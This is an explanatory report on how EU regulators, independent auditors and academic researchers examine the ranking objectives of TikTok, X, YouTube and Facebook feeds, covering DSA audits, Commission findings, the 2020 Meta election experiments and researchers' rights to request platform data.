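TikTok rated the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Those ratings cover the whole category of "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes dangerous challenges and comparing oneself with others. TikTok supported the lower rating with figures on its removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok does not remove. As Isola points out, removal figures do not show whether a user is still getting a fifth video on the same theme. This is good evidence that the published assessment did not measure this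 risk, though TikTok could have better data that it left out.

According to an internal review that Bloomberg reported and Martin describes, TikTok withheld its changes meant to limit repeated exposure to similar videos from a control group of about 10 per cent of users. The group included 16-year-old Chase Nasca, who had watched a series of videos about sadness and suicide before he took his own life in February 2022. Withholding a safety feature from so many people raises an ethical objection, but it also creates the comparison an auditor would want. If TikTok assigned people to the group at random, the difference in how many similar videos the two groups saw would measure how well the safeguard worked, on a scale no outside researcher could match. The Commission can demand such results under Article 67. It could also ask how viewing time changed, which would show whether protecting users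 had a commercial cost.

### Removing viewing time from the ranking

The changes the Commission wants include relying more on explicit preferences, making user controls easier to find and use, testing the algorithm regularly, and disabling viewing time as a recommendation signal.

The last of these could mean removing expected playing time from TikTok's score, or also removing viewing time from the inputs to its predictions. Expected playing time was one of the terms in the simplified formula for the score that the New York Times published in 2021. TikTok could delete that term and still use people's viewing history to predict what they will like or comment on. A user who lingered on weight-loss videos might then keep receiving them, because the model would predict from her viewing time that she was likely to press "like". To stop the loop the Commission describes, TikTok would probably have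 to remove viewing time from the inputs too.

Without viewing time, the system would lose a great deal of information. Narayanan's estimate, quoted earlier, was that TikTok users engage with a little over 5 per cent of the videos they are shown. If that is right, the other 95 per cent or so would provide little information. Explicit signals are also ambiguous. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) notes that some people like or share a video because they think its subject deserves attention, without wanting more of it themselves, and that others save videos to criticise them. So a feed that didn't use viewing time could still be wrong about what its users want, and it might serve them worse on harmless subjects such as cooking.

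An outsider could, however, check this change without seeing any code. An auditor would create many pairs of new accounts, with both accounts in each pair liking, sharing and following the same things. In half the pairs, one account would linger on weight-loss videos while the other scrolled past them. In the remaining pairs, both would scroll past. Paired feeds would differ somewhat anyway, because TikTok varies what it shows. But if they differed more in the first half than in the second, TikTok would still be giving viewing time some weight, and the auditor would not need to estimate how much.

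Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich* that a Commission spokesperson said the aim was to get the feed changed, not to impose a fine, and that TikTok had been cooperative so far. There is no fixed deadline. The November finding was the fifth in the case, and the Commission had not yet reached a final decision on any part that could bring a penalty. It could order interim measures if it saw a risk of serious harm to users. It has also proposed a KIDS Act that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired that provision, so the finding may influence the law even if TikTok successfully contests the finding.

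### What outside audits of TikTok found

The Wall Street Journal had tested the effect of viewing time before the Commission announced its finding. For *Inside TikTok's Algorithm* (2021), it ran more than 100 automated accounts that showed their interests by lingering on videos or rewatching them. One account lingered on sad videos. After 224 videos and about 36 minutes of viewing, 93 per cent of the videos it received were about sadness or depression. TikTok objected that real people have more varied interests than a bot. That is a reason to doubt that real users would see as high a share as 93 per cent, but the experiment still shows that viewing alone was enough to steer the feed.

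Amnesty International's *Driven into Darkness* (2023) compared accounts with and without an interest in mental health. Amnesty's partners ran more than 30 automated accounts posing as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. After five to six hours, almost half the videos shown to accounts with that interest were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times as many as the other accounts received. In *European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok’s addictive harms* (2026), Amnesty cites further research from France, dated October 2025. Amnesty is campaigning for enforcement and has a stake in the result, but the accounts without an interest in mental health give its 2023 figures a baseline that the Journal's figure lacks.

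*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) used viewing histories donated by real users. It estimated that between 30 and 50 per cent of the first thousand videos a person received drew on interests that TikTok had inferred. This figure is not directly comparable with the Journal's 93 per cent, which counted sad videos rather than personalised videos on any subject. Still, it suggests that an ordinary user's feed is much more varied than the bot's. The average could easily hide a small number of people whose feeds do resemble the bot's, and the Commission is worried about those people.

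None of this establishes that viewing time outweighs explicit choices. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022), a sock-puppet audit, even seems to suggest the opposite. In it, following an account influenced the feed most, then liking, then how much of a video the puppet watched. The Commission's finding, however, concerns requests to see less of something. A system can respond weakly to those even if it responds strongly to follows and likes, which are requests to see more.

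To test whether requests to see less of something work, researchers need to vary the use of the button that sends them. Mozilla did this on YouTube for *Does This Button Work?* (2022), using a browser extension installed by more than 20,000 volunteers. When a volunteer rejected a video, the extension sent YouTube one of several kinds of feedback, or none for the control group. "Not interested" prevented only 11 per cent of unwanted recommendations, and "don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent. YouTube is a different system, so the figures may not hold for TikTok, but the study makes the Commission's claim more plausible and shows how an outsider could test it.

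The outside audits therefore support the Commission on the loop between what users watch and what the feed recommends. The public cannot yet check the Commission's claim that the "not interested" button is weak. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* reported poor reproducibility, so the older figures may not describe today's feed.

### X and the order to keep records

In the X case, the Commission has had to track changes to the ranking system during its investigation. On 17 January 2025 it required X to hand over internal documents about its recommender system and any recent changes to it by 15 February. X also had to preserve internal documents about future changes to its algorithms, for the period up to 31 December 2025. Finally, it had to give the Commission access to some of its commercial interfaces, which let software retrieve posts and data in bulk, so that officials could directly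 examine content moderation and how accounts go viral.

The second demand, a retention order, matters because companies routinely overwrite the evidence. Suppose a platform doubled the score of one candidate's posts for three weeks before an election and then removed the rule. An inspector who arrived a month later would find no trace of it in the live system. Feeds saved by researchers might show that the candidate's posts had spread further, but not whether a rule or an unusually popular campaign was responsible. A record of the change would show whether the rule was responsible, and a message between engineers might show who had asked for it.

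At the rate Musk had announced, one change every 24 to 48 hours, X would have made about 170 to 350 changes in the 349 days the order covered, yet its public code had one substantive update. The dates of changes also matter legally, because the Commission must base a fine partly on how long an infringement lasted. It would struggle to prove that duration if it knew only that a rule existed on the day of an inspection.

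A retention order requires a company to keep documents until Commission officials know what to ask for, which places little burden on the company. The order does not itself give the Commission access to the documents, and it cannot preserve reasons that nobody wrote down. Documents about a change are also not enough to reproduce an old ranking. For that, the Commission would need the model's trained parameters, settings and input data from the day of the ranking. These records have become more important as X has moved ranking criteria out of written rules and into a trained model.

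On 26 January 2026, six days after X published that model's code, the Commission extended its investigation of X's recommender to cover the switch to a system based on Grok. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) also announced a separate investigation of Grok's other functions on X, after the spread of manipulated sexual images. The Commission had already been examining the recommender for more than two years, and had fined X in December 2025 over other parts of the case.

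Critics had complained that X's risk reports left Grok out. The DSA requires a very large platform to assess its risks every year and before it introduces a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The Commission is investigating whether X prepared and sent such a report before it deployed Grok's functions. If X did not, officials lack an account from the company, written before deployment, of what it expected Grok to do. They could still demand test results and internal messages from that time, but an assessment written now would be influenced by what has happened since.

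Unlike outside researchers, the Commission could use Article 72 to order access to the trained model behind X's Grok-based ranking and test whether it favours subscribers or one political party. It would have to choose which version to test. If X keeps each version and records the dates on which it ran, officials can test the one that was ranking posts when a suspected infringement took place. Otherwise they can test only the current model.

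## The yearly independent audits of large platforms in the EU

Article 37 of the DSA requires every very large online platform and search engine to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, whereas the Commission has opened cases against only some of the platforms it supervises. The auditor assesses whether the company has met each of its duties under the act, including the Article 27 duty to disclose its main ranking parameters. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) counted 19 providers that published their first audit reports at the end of 2024. The second cycle covered 23 services, according to Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026), writing for KPMG, an accounting firm that carries out some of the audits.

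### Who chooses the auditor, and what the auditor can see

The company chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. The detailed rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), require the company to check first that the auditor is independent and has the necessary expertise, including in recommender systems. The company should avoid a firm that has sold it related services, such as consultancy on the software under audit, but it may hire the firm that audits its accounts.

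The auditor has a right of access to all the data necessary for the audit, including personal data, as well as to documents, computer systems, testing environments, staff and premises. This access can extend to records of how the company makes decisions internally. An auditor could therefore ask for the weights in the live system and the tests that led the company to choose them.

The regulation requires less testing than this access would allow. Auditors must analyse evidence for every duty, but they need to test an algorithm only if they have reasonable doubts about compliance or think a test necessary. They may collect data from the live service or try to provoke failures. The regulation warns that the testing environment a company provides may contain errors and omissions. A system may also behave differently when it can recognise a test, so results from such an environment are weaker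 evidence than records from the live service.

For each duty, the auditor has to reach a conclusion with "reasonable" assurance, which the regulation defines as high but not absolute.

| Conclusion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Positive | The company complied |
| Positive with comments | The company complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or recommends improvements |
| Negative | The company did not comply |

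An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the service negative. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) objects to this rule. In the second round, the accounting firm EY (Ernst & Young) found that Google's five services had met 331 of 352 obligations, or 94 per cent, yet the overall opinion on each service was negative. The objection is reasonable, because an untranslated policy and an unlawful recommender system would each make the overall opinion negative, so readers have to look at the individual conclusions to tell them apart.

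### How auditors tested the disclosure of ranking parameters

Under the delegated regulation, auditors must assess whether a platform's Article 27 disclosure contains any material error or omission that could make it misleading. To do that, they need to know what counts as a "main parameter".

In *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (2025), Peter Chapman of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, compared how platforms defined the term. He found that TikTok took it to mean "broad categories of signals", while Snap, the company behind Snapchat, chose the "primary factors determining output". YouTube and X offered no definition. The difference matters because a list of broad categories could truthfully include "user interactions" without revealing that watching a video counts for more than asking to see fewer like it.

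In its audit of YouTube, EY interviewed managers, read documentation and inspected code. *Independent Audit on YouTube* (EY, 2024) reports that the main parameters in the model's documentation and code matched those published in Google's Transparency Center. EY describes checking "a recommender system" and says it did not examine all of YouTube's algorithms. YouTube recommends videos in several places, so this check does not establish that the parameters match in all of them.

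EY recorded the comparison under Article 27(3), the related duty to let users change how a platform ranks content for them. It also changed the settings and compared the recommendations before and after. It found that users' choices influenced the main parameters and reached a positive conclusion on the duty. Chapman considered this the most robust check of outcomes in the reports he compared.

However, EY did not report how much influence the choices had. An auditor who pressed YouTube's "not interested" button and saw some recommendations change could correctly report an influence, even though Mozilla had found that YouTube still recommended most of the unwanted videos.

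KPMG was more cautious about TikTok than EY was about YouTube. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) quotes KPMG's statement that it could not determine whether users' choices had altered the recommendations appropriately throughout the audit period, because it did not have enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender systems. EY faced the same difficulty, but concluded from code and documentation that the functionality of YouTube's system had not changed significantly between August 2023 and May 2024. Managers also told EY that they had made no significant changes after the session in which they explained the system. YouTube may have been more stable, but outsiders cannot tell from the reports whether KPMG demanded better evidence or TikTok kept worse records.

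According to Chapman, FTI Consulting, which audited X, planned substantive tests of the recommender system but lacked the audit resources to carry them out. X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) leaves out any obligation for which FTI had too little evidence to give assurance.

Methods also varied within a single firm. EY checked that Facebook users could easily find and change their feed settings, but Chapman says this work was apparently desk-based and relied on Facebook's own description of the system and a sample of changes. EY also audited the option without profiling that Article 38 requires. Campaigners had complained that Facebook's version was "non-sticky", meaning that the user's choice did not last. Holznagel notes that EY did not mention this problem, which an auditor would have missed by only confirming that the option existed.

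In the second round, EY found that Google Maps had listed all the main parameters for its community feed, but recommended that Google name "recency" explicitly. Google had covered recency with the phrase "recommendations based on your preferences and past activities". If recency means that newer posts rank higher, few readers could have guessed it from that wording. EY still gave a positive conclusion with comments.

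### Accurate parameters and the company's objective

An accurate list of parameters does not show that a system serves the company's stated objective. Suppose a video platform says its feed helps people find videos they value, and discloses viewing time, likes and comments as its main parameters, in that order. The code uses the same three and gives viewing time the most weight, so the list is accurate. It would be equally accurate whether managers chose viewing time as a proxy for enjoyment or because it increased advertising revenue. The list would also stay the same if the company rejected every change that reduced viewing time, however much users liked the change.

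The audits partly address the question of accuracy, but they do not cover the objective, because auditors assess compliance with the DSA's duties and the act contains no general duty to make a feed serve its stated purpose. Chapman could not tell from the reports whether the auditors had considered the weights when they assessed the most significant criteria.

Article 27 gives auditors a way to address the second question, because it requires platforms to give reasons for the relative importance of their parameters. If a company claimed to favour viewing time because it reflects enjoyment, but its launch records showed that it kept the weight high to sell more advertisements, an auditor could call the published reason misleading. Auditors' right of access is broad enough to obtain those records, but the recommender checks that EY describes for YouTube concern code, settings and documentation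 instead.

EY saw something close to a launch metric when it inspected dashboards and reports that Google used to monitor the recommender's performance. It found no significant change in performance against thresholds set in advance, but its public report does not identify the measure. The dashboards would be valuable evidence of what Google wanted to increase if the measure was time spent or survey satisfaction, but weak evidence if it was accuracy in predicting clicks.

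The auditors limited their claims. EY wrote that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", partly because algorithms may not consistently operate as intended. Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's report on LinkedIn, and called EY's a "white flag". He argues that the possibility of an algorithm departing from its purpose is a reason to investigate it. A more charitable reading is that EY was vouching for compliance with particular duties rather than for the whole system. Even so, a positive conclusion from EY does not prove that YouTube's ranking serves viewers.

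Auditors would have most reason to examine systems' objectives when assessing the duties on risk in Articles 34 and 35. But EY gave no conclusion on these duties for Facebook, nor did KPMG for TikTok. EY explained that the Commission's investigation of Facebook might produce significant contrary evidence. Holznagel replies that nothing in Article 37 allows an auditor to skip assessing a duty because it is under investigation. He points out that FTI audited X's risk assessments despite an open case and reported seeing no evidence of a robust and effective process.

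The auditors' caution protects them from vouching for something the Commission may later find unlawful. It also left the public without an independent conclusion on TikTok's risk assessment in the year the Commission opened its case about the feed.

For YouTube, EY did assess these duties. Holznagel found that EY had mainly reviewed Google's procedure for rating risks, and he could not tell whether it had assessed the risks itself. In the second round, EY asked Google to document its ratings well enough for an auditor to reproduce them, but still gave the risk assessments of all five Google services a positive conclusion with comments.

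### Four reports on the same duties

*Beyond the Checkbox*, a January 2026 study by Solarova and colleagues, compares how auditors tested three sets of duties in the first round. It analyses the published reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, all by EY, and on TikTok, by KPMG, about 180 pages in all.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the recommender works | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the option was available and easy to reach | Lacked evidence for the whole period |
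| Show minors no advertising based on profiling | Inspected a model that estimates age | Accepted the age that users stated | Left the method for determining age unexamined |
| Do not target advertising with sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers could choose only permitted targeting options | Noted that responsibility for a campaign's data was contractual | Tested a filter that blocked banned keywords |

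The study found that the reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in their methods and conclusions on recommender controls, although people use the two platforms differently. It also found that auditors reached negative conclusions on TikTok when they acknowledged limits to their evidence, but reached positive conclusions on the other platforms despite similar difficulties. This could encourage auditors to say less about what they don't know. But the sample included only one KPMG report, so the study cannot determine whether the different conclusions were due to the auditors or the platforms.

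In its audit of YouTube, EY wrote that it had validated "with reasonable accuracy" that the platform's age model distinguished minors from adults, but Solarova and colleagues found neither a method nor an accuracy figure in the report. EY also queried advertising logs to check that users whose declared or estimated age was under 18 received no advertising based on profiling. This is a stronger test than the study's summary suggests, because it uses records of what the system delivered. It would still miss a 15-year-old whom the model had taken for an adult, so its value depends on the model's unreported accuracy.

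Solarova and colleagues recommend adding behavioural audits, in which sock puppets would use the live platform for weeks or months. They outline one with two groups of accounts that share the same interests, one posing as users aged 14 to 17 and the other as users aged 18 to 25. The accounts would use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days, and the researchers would count the advertisements that matched those interests. If the younger group did not receive significantly fewer matching advertisements than the older group, they would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

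That conclusion would go too far. With few accounts, a real difference might not be statistically significant. A platform could also place a gaming advertisement beside a gaming video without using anyone's history, and the auditor would still count it as personalised. The auditor could address both problems by using more accounts and comparing accounts with different histories on the same video.

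Behavioural tests are better suited to checking some of the explanations that platforms give users. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who compared company documents with each other could easily miss such an error. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of sock-puppet studies, and would keep the existing audits for matters that outsiders cannot observe, such as governance and security.

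### Paid auditors, vague standards and redactions

A company that pays its auditor can replace it, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. EY, KPMG and Deloitte did nearly all the first audits, and many of the firms already had relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*. Solarova and colleagues warn of "audit capture", in which financial dependence biases the results, and mention rotating audit firms or funding auditors publicly as alternatives.

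EY responds that professional standards require it to be independent, and it attached an attestation to the YouTube report. The delegated regulation also forbids companies to influence an auditor's methods or conclusions. EY was willing to criticise a client, since it reached 21 negative conclusions on Google's services in the second round. Those that Google describes include terms missing in some official EU languages and slow handling of notices about illegal content. These findings are evidence that the audits are not a formality, but they do not show how EY would act if a negative conclusion threatened the way YouTube ranks videos.

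Vague standards may matter more than payment, because they affect even a conscientious auditor. The delegated regulation directs auditors to base their criteria on the company's own benchmarks, and EY's agreement with Meta ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. For Article 38, EY largely repeated the law in its criteria for YouTube, checking whether Google provided "at least one option for each of their recommender systems" that did not use profiling. For other duties, EY added the company's definitions. Holznagel reports that Facebook set its threshold for "frequently" posting illegal content at seven infringements in a year, and would then block the user for 24 hours.

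Holznagel argues that auditors can use a company's benchmarks for measurement but not to settle what the law means. Under the regulation, however, an auditor who doubts a benchmark may still find the company compliant and add a comment. KPMG (2025) found in its own review that the first reports were generally consistent in structure. This consistency makes it easier to find the same duty in two reports, but the auditors may have tested it by quite different standards.

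Numerical thresholds do not solve the problem either. EY generally treated an error of more than 5 per cent as material, and Google's report gives the same threshold for Article 27(1). This works for counting late replies, but if a list omitted only the most important of 20 parameters, the error would be exactly 5 per cent and so within the threshold. EY could also treat qualitative problems as material, so the result would depend on the auditor's judgement.

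Chapman proposes common definitions and minimum standards of evidence, and he wants the definition of "main parameters" to cover input data and weights. Auditors would then have to check statements like Facebook's 2017 claim that reactions counted "a little more" than likes. Solarova and colleagues warn that overly rigid standards could fail to fit different platforms and new practices. Holznagel considers some disagreement between auditors useful, provided they state how they interpret the law.

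Redactions make these judgements harder to check. The DSA allows companies to remove confidential information from the published audit reports, while the Commission receives the full versions. TikTok redacted its definition of "directly and easily accessible", the standard for the controls that let users change its recommendations, so readers cannot tell how strict a test KPMG applied. Temu, an online marketplace, and XNXX, a pornography site, had not published any audit report by December 2025, according to KPMG (2026), although the Commission had designated both in mid-2024.

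## Researchers' access to platform data, from the 2020 Facebook election studies to EU law

Academic researchers usually explain their methods in far more detail than the auditors of large platforms do, but for a long time they could see a platform's internal data only if the company agreed. The best-known agreement gave academics access to Facebook and Instagram data during the 2020 US presidential election. It led to a large randomised experiment on the feed, and later to a dispute over what the experiment had measured.

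### The 2020 election experiments

Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside academics and chose 15 colleagues to join them. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Meta was closely involved in shaping the research questions and methods but said it had no authority to restrict or tamper with the findings. The project recruited nearly 200,000 participants through invitations in their feeds, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*.

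*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on feed ranking. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group of volunteers saw posts in chronological order, while a control group kept the usual ranked feed.

People on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and were less active there. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Their political attitudes did not change substantially.

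*Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024), an editorial in *Science*, which published the study, describes the default algorithm as presenting posts in the way most likely to keep users on the site. The experiment supports only the weaker claim that the ranked feed kept people there longer than a chronological one. Meta could have obtained that result by optimising for time spent, or by optimising for comments, with the extra time as a by-product. The participants were also unusually heavy users. Those who kept the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time on the platform each day than the average monthly user in the US, according to Scimex, a science news service.

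In a related experiment, the team removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 per cent and left people knowing less about the news, but had no significant effect on polarisation. The drop in untrustworthy content fits what Facebook's own data scientists had found, according to leaked documents, when they reduced the weight on predicted reshares.

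### The dispute over emergency changes to the feed

During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to reduce the spread of false claims of voter fraud. The published study did not report them. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) argued that these changes altered the control group's feed. Readers might conclude that Facebook's normal ranking protects people from misinformation, when the study had partly measured an emergency version.

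Bagchi and colleagues estimated the effect using a separate dataset from Meta that counts views of links to over a thousand news sources. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24 per cent lower than in the surrounding months. In the experiment, the ranked feed had contained 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content than the chronological one.

If the share of untrustworthy content in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the ranked feed was about 59. Had the emergency changes reduced the ranked feed's share by 24 per cent throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76), and the gap between the feeds would shrink from 41 to 22. The correction should be smaller, because the drop began nearly six weeks into the 13-week experiment. On these rough figures, without the changes the ranked feed would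 still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, but by a narrower margin than the study reported.

Bagchi and colleagues compared one period with another without a control group, so they could not separate the effects of Meta's changes from those of everything else that happened after the election. They also counted links to news sites with poor ratings for factual accuracy as untrustworthy content, whereas Guess and colleagues counted all posts by users with two or more reports against them.

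In the original paper, Guess and colleagues had partly answered the criticism by acknowledging that a different ranking system might have given different results. That caveat is relevant to applying the findings to another year's algorithm, but readers could not learn from it that the algorithm changed during the study. University College Dublin reports that Meta defended itself by saying it had no right to approve the paper before publication, although it funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors. Bagchi and colleagues, however, were criticising the conditions of the experiment, not the text. Thorp and Vinson wrote that the studies showed research on social media is complicated and needs more attention.

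The academics had preregistered their experiment, declaring their plan before collecting data so that they could not adjust it to suit the results. Meta did not have to declare changes to its ranking. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company could improve its ranking temporarily because researchers are watching. They do not show that Meta did so, and the election gave it an obvious reason to change the ranking anyway. But without a dated record of changes, an outsider cannot tell whether a company changed its ranking because of the study or for another reason. Working without the company, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X, would not have solved this problem.

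Auditors of a system's objectives may learn more from Meta's later decision to withdraw the emergency changes than from the experiment. Bagchi and colleagues cite Facebook employees who claimed, in internal documents and interviews, that the company withdrew the changes for the sake of growth. If the employees are right, Meta had a ranking that showed people less untrustworthy news and gave it up for commercial reasons. The experiment could not have revealed this, because it compared two feeds and did not examine how Meta chose between rankings.

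Michael Wagner, the project's official independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission". The description still applies to the project's later work. University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) notes that 12 of a newer paper's 30 authors are current or former Meta employees, and that every measurement was made inside Meta's systems. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text. Even the criticism by Bagchi and colleagues depended on Meta's goodwill, since they used a dataset that the company had chosen to share and has not updated since 2022.

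### Public and non-public data under Article 40

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to some of the access that had depended on platforms' permission. It applies to very large online platforms and search engines, and only for research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, fundamental rights, public health or the well-being of minors.

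Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts and their like counts. Researchers, including those at non-profit organisations outside universities, apply directly to the company. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect the data. The platform must provide access without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible.

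Companies usually provide public data through an API, an interface that lets software retrieve information in bulk. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) cites studies in which research APIs left out about half the content that Instagram showed on its Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed. Even a complete set of public posts would be of limited use for auditing what a system is optimised for, because it would not record which posts the platform showed to whom.

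Article 40(4) covers non-public data, which only vetted researchers can request. They must meet the same conditions as researchers who use public data, and must also belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge. Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that decides whether they qualify. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, tells researchers to assess before they apply whether public data would be enough.

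### A request for non-public data, step by step

The procedure comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025.

The researcher starts with the platform's data catalogue. Every very large platform must list data that researchers can request, describe how the data are structured and suggest how to provide access. The published catalogue need not be complete, and researchers may ask for data it leaves out.

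Researchers apply through an online portal that the Commission runs. The application has to describe the data, explain why the project needs them and why the amount is proportionate, and set out how the team will handle risks to privacy and confidentiality. Researchers can send it to the coordinator in their own country, which can give an initial assessment, or to the coordinator in the country where the platform is established, which always makes the decision.

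If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request", a legal demand that sets the start date, end date and conditions of access. The coordinator also publishes an overview on the portal, so other researchers can see what it has approved.

The platform can then ask for an amendment under Article 40(5) on the grounds that it does not have access to the data, or that providing access would create a significant vulnerability for the security of its service or for confidential information, in particular trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative, either another way of providing the same data or different data that would serve the purpose.

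The coordinator decides on the amendment, and the platform has to substantiate its claim. If the platform objects on security or confidentiality grounds, the coordinator considers how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether the conditions already in the request would prevent it. The European Commission states in the regulation that commercial considerations are a reason to change the means of access and do not automatically justify refusing it. A platform that says its ranking weights are a trade secret might therefore have to show them to researchers in a secure room instead of sending a file. The weak point is that the platform can propose different data. If asked for weights, it could offer viewing records and argue that these are enough.

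A platform that disagrees with the coordinator's decision can propose mediation at its own expense. The coordinator can decline, and if mediation fails, the decision stands. Either side can also go to court, where judges have already weighed trade secrets against disclosure in other fields.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on the application | Coordinator | 80 working days, or longer in justified cases |
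| Decision on an amendment | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Proposal of mediation | Platform | 5 working days after that decision |
| Choice of a mediator and start of mediation | Coordinator and platform | 20 working days |
| Mediation | Coordinator and platform | 40 working days |

If both sides used all of this time, the researcher would wait about seven months, plus the time the platform took to object. Once access begins, the platform must supply the documentation needed to understand the data, such as changelogs (dated records of changes). It may not restrict the use of standard analytical tools unless the request allows it to. Guess and colleagues would have learned about the emergency changes from a changelog of the 2020 ranking.

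### Which data would reveal an objective

The regulation lists examples of data that researchers can currently request. The list is in a recital, an introductory passage that guides interpretation, and does not limit what they can request.

| Data | In the list? | What an auditor of objectives could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure logs (what each user saw and did) | Yes | What the feed selects for real users, including those on phones |
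| Predicted scores | Not by name, but the list includes "data related to content recommendations" | How the system valued each post for each user |
| Results of A/B tests | Yes, for new features before deployment | What a proposed change did to time spent, satisfaction and other measures |
| Weights | Not by name | How much each predicted action counts |

Test results would be especially valuable alongside a record of which changes the company kept, because the results alone do not show what it decided. Suppose user satisfaction rose and viewing time fell in 30 of a platform's tests. If the company rejected all 30 changes, viewing time was probably the launch metric, or close to it, even if the company said otherwise in public.

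Predicted scores could reveal the weights even if the platform withheld them. In the example of posts A and B at the start, the like weight was 1 and the reply weight 10. A researcher who had the predictions and the total scores, but neither weight, could write two equations, with x for the like weight and y for the reply weight:

0.10x + 0.01y = 0.20

0.04x + 0.03y = 0.34

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 10. For a system with 30 weights, the researcher would need at least 30 sufficiently different posts and their scores from before any later adjustments. A company that treats its weights as a trade secret therefore has grounds to object to a request for predictions and scores together.

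Whether such requests qualify under the law depends on how the researcher frames the question. "Does the weight on viewing time increase the number of weight-loss videos that teenagers see?" is a question about systemic risk, while "What is TikTok's feed optimised for?" is not one by itself. Answering the first arguably requires the weight, since outsiders cannot isolate its effect by watching feeds. A researcher could also ask for weights and test results to assess whether a platform's safeguards work, a purpose the law expressly allows. A project that only checked whether a company had described its ranking honestly, as with Facebook's 2017 claim about reactions, would be harder to justify unless it linked the false description to a risk.

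Exposure logs can reveal a person's health or politics, so privacy is a serious obstacle to sharing them. Ranking weights contain no personal data, and the main obstacle to sharing them is trade secrecy. The duty to publish results makes that secrecy harder to protect, although a researcher could report that viewing time counted for more than a press of "not interested" without publishing either weight.

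Article 40(4) gives researchers access to data but does not let them run experiments on a platform's users, which the 2020 agreement allowed. If Meta had never tested a chronological feed, a vetted researcher could not require it to do so, and Meta could reply that it had no results to share. The Commission's list also does not mention internal correspondence, so a researcher who found that a company had rejected a change might still not learn why.

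### Asking for data without knowing what exists

To show that data are necessary, a researcher has to know what to ask for. Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026), in *Seeing in the dark*, argue that this requirement could defeat the purpose of the law, because outsiders know too little about platforms to specify in advance what they need. They want coordinators to accept requests for system-level data, which describe how a whole platform operated during a period. For a study of one country's political debate, these data might include all the posts and users in a network instead of only those that match a list of keywords.

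Part of their argument concerns measurement. Polarisation is a property of a population, since a person's views are extreme only in comparison with other people's, so a sample that misses part of the range will measure it wrongly. Measuring polarisation is harder in Europe because researchers cannot simply borrow the liberal–conservative scale they use for the United States. In France, for example, attitudes towards elites, institutions and the EU explain some online behaviour that a left–right scale cannot. Researchers have to find such dimensions in the data before they can ask a narrow question about them.

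Another of their examples is a 2023 study by Faverjon and Ramaciotti, which found that recommender models could learn whether users leaned left or right from the news outlets those users preferred, without any data labelled as political. If a researcher asked for its "political" variables, a platform using such a model could truthfully answer that it had none. With the whole system's data, the researcher could check whether the recommendations divided people along political lines anyway.

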